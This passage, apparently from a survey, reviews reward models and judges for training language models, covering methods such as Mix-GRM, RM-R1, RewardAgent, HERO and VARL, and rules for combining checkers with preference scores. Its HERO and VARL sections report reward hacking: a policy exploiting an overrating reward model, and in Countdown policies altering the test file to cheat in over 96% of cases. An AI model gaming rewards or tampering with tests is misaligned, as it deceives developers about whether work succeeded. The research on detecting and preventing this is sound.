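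After RLVR, the depth model scores the same as the breadth model on preference and 6.2 points higher on correctness. This weakens the claim that the two jobs need opposite kinds of reasoning. If solving the task first interfered with judging preference, the depth model should still trail on preference, but it now beats the baseline on both. Only the breadth model still sacrifices correctness. The mixed model leads the depth model by 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness, but these gaps are small enough that another training run might change them.

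The breadth model's losses are mostly in mathematics. It scored 69.3% on the maths pairs in the original RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for the baseline, but it had the highest score of the four models on the code pairs. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, all four scored between 53% and 56%. These results fit the earlier evidence that writing out a solution helps a judge mainly on problems it can solve. The length of the evaluations can't explain the differences, because the breadth model wrote more per evaluation than the depth model (824 tokens to 702).

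### What the preference scores measure

The equal preference scores are less informative than they look, because several of the "preference" tasks have objectively correct answers. In the chat section of RM-Bench, the wrong answers contain planted factual errors. Zhang and colleagues also count IFEval and RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following as preference, though programs can check the responses in both. The table shows four of the preference components after RLVR. The labels in the RMB benchmark come mainly from GPT-4, with some human checking.

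| Evaluations used in training | Human votes (PPE) | RMB helpfulness | RewardBench Chat | RM-Bench chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (baseline) | 65.8 | 73.8 | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| Breadth only | 66.0 | 79.2 | 86.2 | 70.1 |
| Depth only | 66.0 | 75.4 | 85.3 | 75.6 |
| Mixed | 65.9 | 78.1 | 86.2 | 72.7 |

The depth model's best result relative to the others is on RM-Bench chat, where it had to find factual errors. On the other three components, which are closer to real preference, the breadth model averages 77.1%, the mixed model 76.7%, the depth model 75.6% and the baseline 74.2%. By this stricter measure, the breadth model keeps a small advantage after RLVR.

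Most of that advantage, however, comes from RMB, where GPT-4 produced most of the labels. On the human votes, the four models score within 0.2 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error of roughly 1 point for about 10,000 votes. How a judge reasons therefore had no measurable effect on how well it predicted people's choices, but it did affect how well it predicted GPT-4's, perhaps because GPT-4 also works through a list of criteria.

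### Did the model learn to choose its own method?

Mix-GRM has to infer which form suits a task, since the request doesn't specify whether it concerns preference or correctness. After supervised training, it used the right form 73% of the time, even though every training example had the right form. After RLVR, this rose to 95%. Because the reward depended only on the verdict, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned on its own which form is best for each kind of task.

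The rise is notable, but supervised training had already taught the model which form goes with which task, so RLVR may simply have strengthened that habit. A better test of whether RLVR can discover the matching would start with a model that had learned both forms on randomly chosen tasks and check whether RLVR produced the same matching.

A high rate of matching may also be a weakness, because most real requests involve both preference and correctness. One example is the clinic letter that a worried patient wants explained. To compare two explanations of it, a judge should work out what an HbA1c of 6.1% means and consider whether the patient will understand the answer. But Mix-GRM has learned to do one or the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it rigid on mixed tasks. They propose building benchmarks for such tasks, which their own results don't cover.

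Zhang and colleagues showed that one judge can supply the training signal for both kinds of skill. The judge, Mix-GRM, compared answers to 10,000 general requests and 40,000 maths problems, and they used DPO to train a Llama-3-8B policy on its choices. The policy's average score rose from 5.3 to 12.1 on two tests of instruction following and from 45.0 to 46.4 on four tests of mathematics. Training with four other judges gave scores of 10.5 to 12.0 and 45.6 to 45.9, so the choice of judge made much less difference than training on a judge's choices at all. The judges differed more when they picked the best of ten solutions to problems from MATH. Mix-GRM picked a correct solution 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1, an earlier judge that also adapts its method to the task.

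### Sorting the request first

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the sorting explicit by prompting its judge to label each request as "chat" or "reasoning". For reasoning, the judge solves the problem and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes and weights a list of criteria, explains its choices and then compares the answers. Training has two stages, much like Mix-GRM's. The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 evaluations from stronger models, and then reinforcement learning rewards correct verdicts.

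Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on the original RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With criteria or solutions as well | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
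| With sorting as well | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With imitation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Sorting requests into the two kinds raised the Reasoning score by 2.1 points and lowered the Chat score by 0.7. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain in the average score, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on treating the two kinds of request differently. The Reasoning section is also a weak test, because many of its correct answers can be identified from their style. On RM-Bench, which controls for style, the strongest RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on mathematics and 74.1% on code, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models.

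The choice of starting model affected the balance between preference and correctness more than sorting did. Chen and colleagues trained some judges from ordinary Qwen models and others from versions that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version scored 2.2 points higher on RM-Bench, which mostly tests correctness, but 11.3 points lower on RMB. At 32 billion, it scored 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench and 3.2 points lower on RMB. Small models seem to lose more general judgment when they specialise in reasoning, but the evidence for a trend is weak, because the loss on RMB was smallest at 14 billion parameters (0.7 points).

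One of the paper's examples shows a problem with having only two categories. When a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 labels the request as chat, as its prompt directs it to do with factual conversation, so it doesn't work out its own answer. It weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. With these weights, a less accurate answer could still win overall, whereas under the strict order that Tan and colleagues proposed, style should never outweigh an error.

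Putting accuracy first also helps only if the judge's information is correct. RM-R1 marked down one answer partly for listing vision loss, which it judged untypical of the disease. Vision loss is a known complication, though not one of the most common symptoms. Chen and colleagues present this evaluation as a success because the judge relied on the content of the answers, but it could check that content only against what it had learned in training.

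In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used reinforcement learning to train one judge on both kinds of request. They converted prompts with and without checkable answers into the same task, in which a program can check the judge's verdict. Their judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether the responses were correct, which resembles both the breadth and the depth forms. The researchers report that J1 beat DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on some benchmarks.

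### One number for everything

A judge may not need separate methods for preference and correctness. Skywork-Reward-V2 gives every answer a single number without writing any reasoning, and it has the highest scores on both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations among the small judges below. The scores for Mix-GRM and RM-R1 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang and colleagues, late September 2026). The last two columns show each judge's gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain, assuming a maximum score of 75% for votes and 100% for correctness.

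| Judge | How it judges | Votes (%) | Correctness (%) | Distance covered, votes (%) | Distance covered, correctness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | One number | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82 | 50 |
| Mix-GRM (8B) | Breadth or depth | 65.9 | 63.8 | 64 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Writes principles, then scores | 64.7 | 59.8 | 59 | 20 |
| DRM-Multi-8B | Samples from a distribution of scores | 62.5 | 63.8 | 50 | 28 |
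| RM-R1-7B (Distill) | Sorts the request first | 57.1 | 66.0 | 28 | 32 |

The generative judges each seem to be better at one job than the other. RM-R1-7B is relatively weak on votes, while DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's generative reward model, is weak on correctness. Skywork's model beats them on both measures, so a small model can be good at both jobs. Its lead presumably comes from its 26 million carefully filtered training pairs, since its design is the oldest of the five.

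These are Skywork's own figures, which Wang and colleagues reused. But this model also did better than the older Skywork one in Jia and colleagues' independent test on everyday and creative requests. That result supports the improvement on preference, though not the exact figures. On correctness, half of the gap remains for Skywork's model.

Wang and colleagues argue that a single score can't represent disagreement, because an answer that half of people love and half hate gets the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre. Their diffusion reward model uses an existing reward model to turn the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small added network then uses that list to refine random noise, step by step, into a set of scores. Repeating this 32 times with different noise gives a distribution of scores.

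The main version, DRM-Multi-8B, produces scores for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It scored 1.9 points higher on votes and 2.4 points higher on correctness than ArmoRM, an older model trained on the same data. Both gains are modest, and DRM-Multi did slightly worse on votes than the reward model it was built on (62.5% versus 63.1%). In Wang and colleagues' own JudgeBench results, it scored 58.6%, below GPT-4o (59.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8%), although they write that it beats both.

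The model's ordinary score is the average of the 19 qualities, so it has no rule that puts correctness first. The spread of the scores is more useful because it indicates how certain the model is. When the model skips the 30% of cases where it is least certain, its accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rises from 80.8% to 88.1%. When it picks among answers with checkable results, the same rule raises accuracy by only 2.8 points on average and by 1.0 point on code. The spread comes from data about how people rate answers, which may explain why it indicates disagreement better than error.

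The paper also shows that annotators disagreed about correctness almost as much as about helpfulness. In a dataset where several annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4, their helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43.5% of the answers, and their correctness ratings differed by that much for 42.0%. A model that learns a "correctness" score from such ratings is still learning opinions about correctness, which may be one reason why Nemotron's separate correctness score failed to distinguish right from wrong answers in mathematics and code.

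### Do both abilities improve with scale?

If one model can do both jobs, a larger model trained on more data might improve at both. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* with 15 million response pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair had more net votes. They then measured the models' Bradley–Terry loss, which is lower when predictions are better, on 12 other test sets.

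The results differed by type of test:

- On tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily with more data for all three sizes.
- On tests with checkable answers, the 1.5-billion model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on some and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA. The 72-billion model improved on all of them.
- On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't lower the loss for any size and sometimes raised it. The 7-billion and 72-billion models did about equally well.

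The researchers suspected that style was hiding an improvement in the last group. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 continued to favour long, formatted answers. When they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The loss also didn't fall on HelpSteer2, a set of ratings by trained annotators. Style can't explain that result, because adjusting for it made little difference there.

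Human disagreement probably explains part of it. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same answer in every pair. A perfect judge would then have an average loss of 0.56, only 0.13 lower than a judge that always predicts 50%. The loss on checkable answers, by contrast, can fall to nearly zero. Disagreement doesn't explain why the loss sometimes rose, though. It perhaps rose because Stack Exchange users want different things from an answer than other people do.

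The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary preference data, either about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 or about 800,000 from the RLHFlow collection. The table shows accuracy on human votes and average accuracy on the five correctness tests in Preference Proxy Evaluations. These scores are adjusted for style, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

| Further training data | Model size | Votes, without → with Stack Exchange training (%) | Correctness, without → with (%) |
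| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 7 billion | 63.3 → 64.9 | 64.4 → 65.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72 billion | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.5 → 70.8 |
| RLHFlow | 7 billion | 66.2 → 66.8 | 68.3 → 69.4 |
| RLHFlow | 72 billion | 68.1 → 68.9 | 73.5 → 74.8 |

Here both abilities improve with size. In the last two rows, the larger model with Stack Exchange training scores 2.2 points higher on votes and 5.3 points higher on correctness than the smaller one. If the ceiling for votes is about 75%, these gains are similar as shares of the range from chance to the maximum score, at 9% for votes and 11% for correctness.

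Stack Exchange training also improved the scores on votes in every row, though on its own it had not improved scores on subjective tests. The models had apparently learned something from it about preference that they could apply only after seeing what annotators and ordinary users wanted.

A smaller experiment suggests that this knowledge is quite general. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. When trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site, the model matched 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes and scored 62.0% on correctness. Pairs from the whole of Stack Exchange gave almost the same scores (62.8% and 62.1%). Pairs from Reddit, a general discussion site, gave 55.1% and 59.4%. A model can evidently learn a good deal about what people like elsewhere from votes about mathematics, perhaps because the qualities of a good mathematical explanation,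 such as clarity and answering the question asked, matter in most other answers too.

### Five standards for code

Judging code means reconciling more than two standards. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, built a benchmark of about 8,900 response pairs in eight programming languages, covering five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. They tested more than 50 reward models and found them weak at judging anything beyond functional correctness.

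Four of the five criteria have at least a partly objective standard. A developer can time a program, measure its memory use, and show that an attack on it works. Readability depends more on the reader. The weakness of existing judges is therefore more likely to come from their training data than from a simple gap between judging facts and judging taste, because developers usually label code pairs by whether the programs pass their tests.

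Paul and colleagues collected more than 350,000 response pairs covering all five criteria, many from changes programmers made to code on GitHub. They used these and about 110,000 general pairs to train Themis-RM, a family of scalar reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The user names one or more criteria in the prompt, and the model scores the program on those.

Suppose two sorting programs both pass every test, but program A is faster and uses ten times as much memory as program B. A should score higher for speed and B for memory use, so no single ranking can be right for both. If the training data mixed such pairs without naming the criteria, the Bradley–Terry loss would push the two scores together, as it does when labellers disagree. Naming the criterion in the prompt removes the conflict. Paul and colleagues report that this let one scalar model learn five criteria with little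 interference between them, and that training on the other four didn't necessarily harm its judgment of functional correctness.

Jia and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea, since their judge was far less accurate when it scored each answer separately. The kind of criterion may explain the difference, because whether a program is open to attack depends mostly on that program, while a quality such as "detailed" is relative to other answers.

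### One model, one score or one instruction?

Whether these systems count as a single judge depends on whether "single" means using one set of weights, giving each answer one overall number or verdict, or following the same instructions for every task.

| Judge | Model | Score or verdict | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One | One number | None needed |
| DRM-Multi | One, with an added network | 19 scores, averaged into one | None needed |
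| Mix-GRM | One | One verdict | The same for every task |
| RM-R1 | One | One verdict | The same, with a branch for each kind of request |
| Themis-RM | One | One number for each choice of criteria | Names the criteria |

All five show that one set of weights can hold both abilities. Themis-RM differs from the others because the developer chooses the criteria. It is still one judge in practice, since the developer trains and runs a single model, and what it learns about code from one criterion can help with another. But a developer who cares about both security and speed has to either ask for two scores and decide how to combine them, as with two separate models, or name both criteria and accept whatever balance the model has learned.

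For the clinic letter, such a judge could score the accurate explanation higher for correctness and the reassuring one higher for clarity. That would reveal the conflict between the standards, but it wouldn't settle which answer to give the patient. If the model wrongly treats 6.1% as a normal result, asking it to apply a different criterion won't correct the error, whereas a second, independent model might not share it.

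If a single instruction worked for every task, the developer would not have to choose criteria, but small models have trouble following one. Yue and colleagues had a language model write one judging guide for all four subjects in JudgeBench, with different procedures for different kinds of question. The guide helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which sometimes did slightly worse with it.

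Their separate guides carried over between tests of mathematics and code but could conflict between two kinds of conversation. A guide for the Reasoning section of the original RewardBench raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2's Math domain from 59% to 71%, exactly as much as the guide for Math did. But a guide for detecting false statements lowered the same model's score on Focus from 74% to about 69%, and the Focus guide made it worse at detecting false statements. These two guides conflicted even though neither domain is a test of taste.

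The judge could instead write new criteria for each request, as RM-R1 does. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested how much the quality of such criteria matters, using the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model wrote several lists of criteria for each of 300 examples, and GPT-5 graded the lists.

| Judge built on | No criteria | Random list | Good list | Poor list |
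| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

Good lists of criteria raised the judges' accuracy by 8 to 14 points, poor lists lowered it by about 11 or 12, and a random list made little difference. The benefit of good lists is probably overstated, because GPT-5 graded the lists partly by how well they distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, so lists that pointed to the right answer were more likely to count as good. The harm from poor lists is probably overstated for the same reason, but both results show that the judges followed the criteria they were given.

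Kawabata and Sugawara then trained one model to write helpful criteria and another to detect misleading ones. If the second model classifies a list of criteria as misleading, it judges the responses without the list. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as with criteria written by a model four times as large. With Tulu 3, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 58.3%, well short of the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's criteria.

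## How are separate checkers and preference models combined?

A developer can use a verifier for correctness and a separate reward model for preference, instead of training one model to judge both. The verifier is often a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends programs wherever the task allows them. A program takes almost no compute to run and is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned model. The guide reserves learned rewards for qualities that programs mostly can't check, such as open-ended helpfulness.

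Most requests need to be judged on both correctness and preference, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the two scores. With a poor rule, a well-written but wrong answer can still rank first even after the verifier has marked it incorrect.

### RewardAgent

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe a system called RewardAgent, which adds two kinds of check to an ordinary reward model. It works in four steps:

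1. A language model acts as a router. It reads the request and a short description of each check, then decides which checks to run.
2. If the request calls for facts, a factuality agent compares two answers. It finds the main claims on which they conflict, writes a search query for each, gathers evidence from Google or from the language model's own knowledge, and scores both answers against that evidence.
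3. If the request sets hard constraints, such as a length or a format, another agent lists them and writes a short Python program to test each one. When a program crashes, the agent uses the error message to rewrite it. The score is the share of constraints that the answer meets.
4. A final step adds these scores to a preference score from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. Every score has a weight of 1.

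Suppose a user asks for a description of the first Moon landing in under 100 words, and the two answers date it to 1968 and 1969. The router should select both the factuality check and the word-count check. The factuality agent only has to look up the year, a program counts the words, and ArmoRM scores the writing. Checking only the differences between answers takes far fewer searches than checking every claim.

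Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and a new benchmark called IFBench. IFBench has 444 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its IFBench column covers the hardest pairs, where the rejected answer breaks a single constraint.

| Judge | RM-Bench chat, normal | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench knowledge | IFBench, hardest pairs | Overall |
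| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

ArmoRM and GPT-4o mini are weak judges on their own, but RewardAgent, which combines them, beats DeepSeek-R1 overall. Its biggest gain over ArmoRM is on the hard RM-Bench comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. DeepSeek-R1 is still better on knowledge questions. Giving RewardAgent access to Google lowered its JudgeBench score on these questions from 68.2% to 60.7%, a difference of about 12 of the 154 pairs. The researchers suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material.

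Adding a second model's opinion doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factuality agent with a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to score the answers, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the code-writing agent in the same way lowered the IFBench score from 75.5% to 60.4%.

To measure the effect of routing errors, the researchers also chose the right check for each benchmark themselves. This raised the GPT-4o mini version's scores by only 2 to 4 points. The Llama version improved from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. Its factuality agent could evidently judge these pairs, but poor routing had removed most of the benefit.

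In best-of-32 sampling, RewardAgent picked better answers than ArmoRM on factual questions and on two tests of instruction following. Choosing the checks by hand improved the results further.

Peng and colleagues then used each judge to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which they trained with DPO. The pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by various models, or from the policy's own answers. In this experiment, RewardAgent ran on Llama.

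| Source of answers and judge | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | IFEval (constraints) | CELLO (complex instructions) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Own answers, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
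| Own answers, RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

With the policy's own answers, RewardAgent gave better results than ArmoRM on every test. With UltraFeedback, it did slightly worse than ArmoRM on three of the five tests shown. The TriviaQA results are the most relevant to the question of separate systems. Training on ArmoRM's preferences lowered the policy's factual accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and adding the checks prevented that loss but produced little gain.

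### Rules for combining scores

RewardAgent routes each request to the relevant checks and then adds up the scores. Developers have at least four rules to choose from, and can mix them:

- Routing by prompt type sends a maths problem to the verifier and a request for a poem to the preference model.
- A weighted sum adds the verifier's score to the preference score multiplied by a weight.
- A gate counts the preference score only for answers that pass the check. Answers that fail get 0.
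- Scaling within groups ranks the passing answers by preference inside a narrow band of scores, and the failing answers inside a lower band.

Suppose a question has three candidate answers. A is correct but dull, and has a preference score of 0.4. B is correct and well written, and scores 0.7. C is wrong but eloquent, and scores 0.9. Passing the check is worth 1. The table shows the reward for each answer, first when the checker is right about all three and then when it wrongly fails B. In the last row, the bands extend 0.05 on either side of 0 and 1.

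| Rule | A | B | C | A, B and C if the checker wrongly fails B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routed to the verifier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Routed to the preference model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Weighted sum, preference weight 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Weighted sum, preference weight 3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.7 |
| Gate | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Scaled within groups | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.95, −0.05, 0.05 |

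In a weighted sum with preference weight w, A scores 1 + 0.4w and C scores 0.9w. C overtakes A once w exceeds 2, and B once w exceeds 5. No value of w is natural, because reward models use different scales. If the preference scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, C would beat B by 9 points to 8 at w = 1.

A gate puts correctness before style, as Tan and colleagues recommend, and needs no weight. But a gate that multiplies the two scores works only if preference scores are positive, and Bradley–Terry scores can be negative because they have no fixed zero. If a developer subtracted 1 from all the preference scores, the gate would give A −0.6, B −0.3 and C 0, and C, the wrong answer, would win. Converting the preference score to a probability avoids this problem.

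The rules also differ in how they handle a checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly fails B, then at weight 1 the eloquent but wrong answer C outranks B, while under a gate B earns nothing. In best-of-N, both rules then return A, so the user loses only some polish. The mistake matters more in training, because the policy learns from the rewards of all three answers and would learn to avoid answers like B.

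A gate can also make some prompts useless for training. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer fails the check, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Scaling within groups: HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed the scaling rule to keep some learning signal on such prompts. Their method, HERO, first sorts the answers to a prompt by whether they pass the check. It then finds where each answer's reward-model score r lies between the lowest and highest scores in its group:

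position = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

reward for a failing answer = −α + 2α × position

reward for a passing answer = (1 − β) + 2β × position

HERO sets α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for others, so every passing answer scores at least 0.8 higher than every failing one. It also gives more weight to prompts whose reward-model scores vary most.

The formula ignores how large the original differences were. If the lowest and highest scores in a group are 0.70 and 0.71, it spreads them as far apart as it would spread 0.1 and 0.9. The narrow bands also offer less protection when all the answers fail, because the usual version of GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the spread of rewards within the group.

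Tao and colleagues first measured each system's error rates on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check automatically. One version of the math-verify program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, rejected only 8% of the right answers at its most lenient threshold, but accepted 46% of the wrong ones. The two make nearly opposite mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them.

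They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 maths problems with each kind of reward. The "hard" tests are those whose answers a program can't reliably check, so GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard ones.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests |
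| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column. Training with the checker alone on hard-to-check problems left the model slightly worse on the easy tests than before training, presumably because the checker rejected so many right answers. With a second, weaker starting model, HERO's advantage over the better single reward was smaller, about 2 points after training on easy-to-check problems.

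HERO outperformed a plain weighted sum of the same two scores, mostly because it kept passing and failing answers apart. The plain sum reached at best 58.7% on the easy tests and 61.4% on one of the hard tests, compared with 58.3% and 61.0% for the checker alone. HERO scored 60.8% and 69.4% without its extra weighting of prompts, and 62.0% and 73.2% with it.

Much of HERO's gain seems to come from compensating for the checker's false rejections. Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones. When they replaced math-verify with a more tolerant checker, a prompted language model, and used no reward model, the average on the hard tests rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, more than half the way to HERO's 66.3%.

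These results don't show how HERO would work with a general preference model. AceMath scores mathematics, so a failing answer with a high AceMath score has a fair chance of being right. A general preference model might rank the most eloquent wrong answers highest among the failing ones, as it does with C in the example.

Using the reward model, AceMath, alone was risky even in mathematics. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 training steps. In the same run, the policy's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The policy had learned to produce answers that AceMath overrated, and there was no checker to reject them.

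### What a check leaves out

A policy can also pass every test in a way that nobody wants. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may replace the whole program with one that passes the tests but the programmer doesn't recognise. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, a method meant to prevent this by adding a learned signal of human-likeness to the verifiable reward.

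VARL trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's output from human examples. The reward is

reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × (probability that a human wrote it)

This is a gate, since failing outputs receive zero reward. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to detect any habit that the policy overuses. If the policy matched the human examples perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than chance, and every correct output would receive a reward of 0.5.

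Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks and compared it with training on the pass-or-fail reward alone.

| Task and measure | Before VARL (%) | After VARL (%) | Result with the pass-or-fail reward alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing: programs that pass all tests | 50 | 65 | Similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs |
| Stories: wins against human stories | 2 | 22 | Slightly more wins, but over half of the stories had an ominous tone |
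| Countdown: arithmetic problems actually solved | 20 | 60 | The policy cheated in over 96% of cases |

In bug fixing, the policy trained on tests alone rewrote programs despite instructions not to. The policy trained with VARL made edits that closely matched human fixes in size. Training only to imitate the human fixes also produced small edits, but hardly improved accuracy. A model can easily learn from examples that human fixes are short, but learning why they work is much harder.

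In the story task, the "verifier" was another language model that decided whether a generated story was better than a human one. Both parts of the reward were therefore learned judgments, so the task doesn't separate checking from preference. The result does show how a single learned judge can distort style. Only about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, and VARL stayed much closer to the human range than training with a single learned judge did.

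In Countdown, the policy has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It submits its solution together with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by altering that file. The examples for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them also cheated, so "human-likeness" here meant similarity to a model that mostly didn't cheat. With VARL, cheating fell to about 1%. The usual safeguard, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, left it above 96%.

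Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. This made little difference in bug fixing, where both scores were higher for small, working edits. In Countdown, a solution that cheated still earned the full point for passing when the scores were added, so the reward discouraged cheating less. With multiplication, either system can reject an answer on its own, so the discriminator could make up for a faulty test.

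The usefulness of human-likeness as a reward depends on the features the discriminator learns from. When the researchers gave it the full stories, it relied heavily on length and made training unstable, so they had to give it summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead. Even with summaries, the method rewards resemblance to the examples, so it can't by itself make a policy write better than the people it imitates.

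### What developers do

Developers of released models have mostly used checkers for some types of request and preference models for others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning, and gives DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as an example. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used rules to reward answers to reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests.

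StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a more recent system with the same division. STEP3-VL-10B is a 10-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. When the task is to locate something in a picture, a formula measures how close the answer is to the true position. For other checkable questions, a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the answer with a known correct one. It accepts equivalent forms that a simple program would miss and penalises right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

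For open-ended requests, a generative reward model compares the policy's answer with one from a stronger model. Penalties discourage answering in the wrong language and expressing unjustified certainty. If the answer contains an invented reference or link, the reward is zero regardless of the comparison, so the preference system effectively includes a pass/fail check.

StepFun trained on the two kinds of reward one after the other, so it didn't need to weight correctness against preference. The model trained for 600 rounds with verifiable rewards, then 300 with preference rewards, and then 500 more with verifiable rewards to teach it to combine several lines of reasoning. StepFun sorted the questions in advance. The first stage used only questions on which four separate checks by GPT-OSS-120B agreed, and the preference stage used only questions without a checkable answer.

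The report doesn't compare this arrangement with a single mixed reward, so it isn't evidence that separation works better. It does show a drawback of sorting by request. The patient's request to have a clinic letter explained has many good answers and no single reference answer, so it would probably go to the preference stage. The penalties there cover invented references and overconfidence, but nothing specifically checks a claim that an HbA1c of 6.1% is normal. The generative reward model would have to detect that error itself.

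RewardAgent could in principle handle this request better, because it can combine a factual check with a preference score. Its factuality agent should find that the two explanations disagree about the result and look up the range. The improvement depends on the router selecting the check and on the factual score having enough weight to override a preference for the friendlier tone.

### Yes-or-no criteria

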